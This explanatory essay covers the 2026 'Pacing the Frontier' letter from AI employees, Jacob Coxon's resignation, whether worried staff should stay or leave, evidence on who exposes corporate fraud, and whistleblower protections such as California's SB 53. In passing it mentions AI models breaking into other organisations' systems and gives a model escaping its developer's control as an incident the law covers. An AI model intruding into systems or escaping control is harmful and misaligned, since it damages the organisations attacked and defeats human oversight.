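*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), the largest recent appeal by AI employees, warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results. It asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and oversight that would let the world "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but did not ask the employees' own companies for anything.

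Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the letter's signatories wanted the option to slow down if it became necessary and were not asking anyone to do so now. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, and later more than 1,300.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Signing was therefore unlikely to endanger anyone's career at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people would oppose their managers. The support of senior people does show that worry about the pace of AI extended beyond a few dissidents.

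The signatories addressed the government because, they wrote, each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The same pressure exists in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where a careful leader can lose to a careless rival. An engineer who persuaded only her own company to stop might achieve as little as Google's staff did when the Pentagon found other contractors.

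Competition law provides another reason, because companies that agree with each other to slow down may be breaking it. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of making such an agreement at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can coordinate, but Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

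Neither reason prevents a company from preparing to slow down. John Schulman, a signatory who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The letter had produced few visible results by mid-September. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that development seemed to have paused at the leading companies but that they had no formal agreement. The White House was planning to vet powerful models before their release, but little of this can be attributed to the letter, which by its own description built on work already under way to monitor releases.

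On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had endorsed it (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Within two days President Trump had rejected the idea, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Congress was divided and inactive, according to Garekar (2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

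David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they only wanted rules that favoured them. This is too harsh, since a company may sincerely want a rule that would hurt it too much to follow alone. But a company in the lead may lose less from a general slowdown than its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge in November, when it delayed pretraining of its next model.

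### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were locked in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press article that Fortune carried as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

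His financial position makes him more believable. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still held a stake in OpenAI, so criticising that company could have lowered the value of his own assets.

His account of Anthropic is less damning than his posts suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. He had worked there only briefly, and his prediction fits the economic models but does not document misconduct.

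Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, saw this support from current staff as the main difference from earlier resignations.

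The two men's posts are good evidence that some senior staff are deeply worried, because a company preparing to sell shares has little to gain from its own experts saying it has no plan. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate, and agreement between colleagues who have discussed the same ideas for years does not make it a measurement. The posts also suggest that senior staff at Anthropic could contradict its reassuring public image without immediately losing their jobs, though junior employees might not feel as safe.

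Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do. But Coxon had suggested that the solution might require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving AI models' abilities (paddo, 2026). Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he wrote in his essay that slowing the pace did not mean halting training. Paddo's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*, compared Coxon's demands with what Amodei offered and concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

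That was a fair description of the first five days. Coxon's resignation may have contributed to the November delay, but he was one of many sources of pressure. AI models had broken into other organisations' systems in July, members of Congress were demanding action, and midterm elections were approaching. OpenAI's response is just as hard to attribute to his resignation. Altman announced on 12 September that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, but Nolan had reported three days earlier that the planned sale had already slipped towards the next year. OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

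### Whether to stay

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. The usual argument for staying is that a company will replace a worried employee with someone less worried and build the same models, with one fewer person to ask for another test. Employees can also do safety research on models that outsiders can't use, and they may notice problems early. Scandals tended to follow when better-trained financial advisers left a firm, which offers some indirect support for the argument, though those advisers may have left because they saw the trouble coming.

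The opposing argument is that respected safety researchers give a company credibility with customers, regulators and recruits, and some of those recruits will make its models more powerful. Suppose a researcher's work lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, and her replacement's would lower it by 0.03. She does more good by leaving if her reputation helps the company hire people whose work raises the chance by more than the difference, 0.02 points. Nobody can measure these effects, so people on each side can sincerely believe they are right.

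Hirschman thought that people in this position tend to stay too long. He drew on former official James Thomson's account of how the US government treated doubters during the Vietnam War. Colleagues accepted them as official dissenters, let them speak and discounted what they said because it was predictable. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". This treatment let the doubters feel they had done their duty and let everyone else feel they had heard both sides.

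Hirschman also noticed that the argument for staying seems stronger as an organisation gets worse, because there is more harm to prevent. An employee who accepts this argument may never find a reason to leave. She could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what would make her resign, such as the company releasing a model that had failed a required test.

Resigning and speaking out can also reinforce each other. Coxon's resignation gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to speak, and their agreement made Coxon harder to dismiss as a disgruntled newcomer. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees soon afterwards, and David Robinson, who had overseen its safety reports, resigned.

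### Who exposes corporate fraud

These cases are few, and they are famous partly because the employees attracted attention. Studies of corporate fraud cover many more. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, 7%. The study can't show how many frauds employees noticed and kept quiet about, or how many nobody exposed.

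Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

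Later studies used better comparisons. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits by whistleblowers. The government joined a larger share of these suits and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract weak claims. Berger and Lee (2022) studied a whistleblower reward programme that Congress created for the SEC in 2010. Accounting fraud became less common at companies newly exposed to such rewards, compared with companies that already faced similar state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. This suggests that the prospect of whistleblowing can change what firms do before anyone reports anything.

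This evidence is also somewhat at odds with the day-care experiment, in which a small payment seemed to weaken a sense of duty. Whistleblower rewards can reach millions of dollars, which may outweigh any such effect.

Whistleblowers often face retaliation. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name, the person said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Whistleblowers in famous cases may be treated unusually harshly, but surveys of ordinary employees also find a lot of retaliation. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's surveys of American workers, 44% of those who reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered for it, rising to 79% in 2020. The exact figures are hard to trust because they changed so much in three years and rely on employees' own accounts, but even 44% would be enough to discourage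 many people from reporting misconduct.

### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report something illegal. California, for example, forbids companies to punish an employee for telling the authorities or a manager about something she reasonably believes is illegal. But a company can release a dangerous product without breaking any law, especially when the technology is new. The signatories of the 2024 letter gave this as a reason for wanting a right to warn.

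California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

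The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. The table shows how these rules apply to invented cases.

| Who reports what, and to whom | Does SB 53 protect the report? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model could help make a biological weapon | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
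| The same tester tells a newspaper | No |
| An engineer with no safety duties tells the attorney general | No |
| A safety tester tells her manager that a chatbot gradually makes its users dependent | Probably not, because the harm builds up over years instead of in a single incident |

SB 53 also protects these employees when they report violations of SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which were previously only promises, so a tester who sees her company ignore its framework can now report an illegal act.

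Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief senior officers and directors every quarter. Executives would find it harder to claim that a warning had never reached them, though the law doesn't require them to agree with the warning.

Other laws help in limited cases. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act since August 2026, and they sometimes protect people who go to the press. In the United States, an employee who finds that a company has misled its investors about safety can report it to the SEC and may receive between 10% and 30% of any penalties above $1 million. This matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. However, people can't expect a reward for reporting a danger that the company has neither caused illegally nor lied about, because there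 is no penalty to share.

None of these American laws would clearly have protected Coxon if he had published his warnings while still working at Anthropic. He was a pretraining researcher, he addressed the public, and he described a race rather than a violation of the law. An employee who publicly reveals confidential details also risks a lawsuit. The law therefore gives people a reason to share specific warnings only in private. This may be why open letters and resignation posts so often lack the details some readers want.
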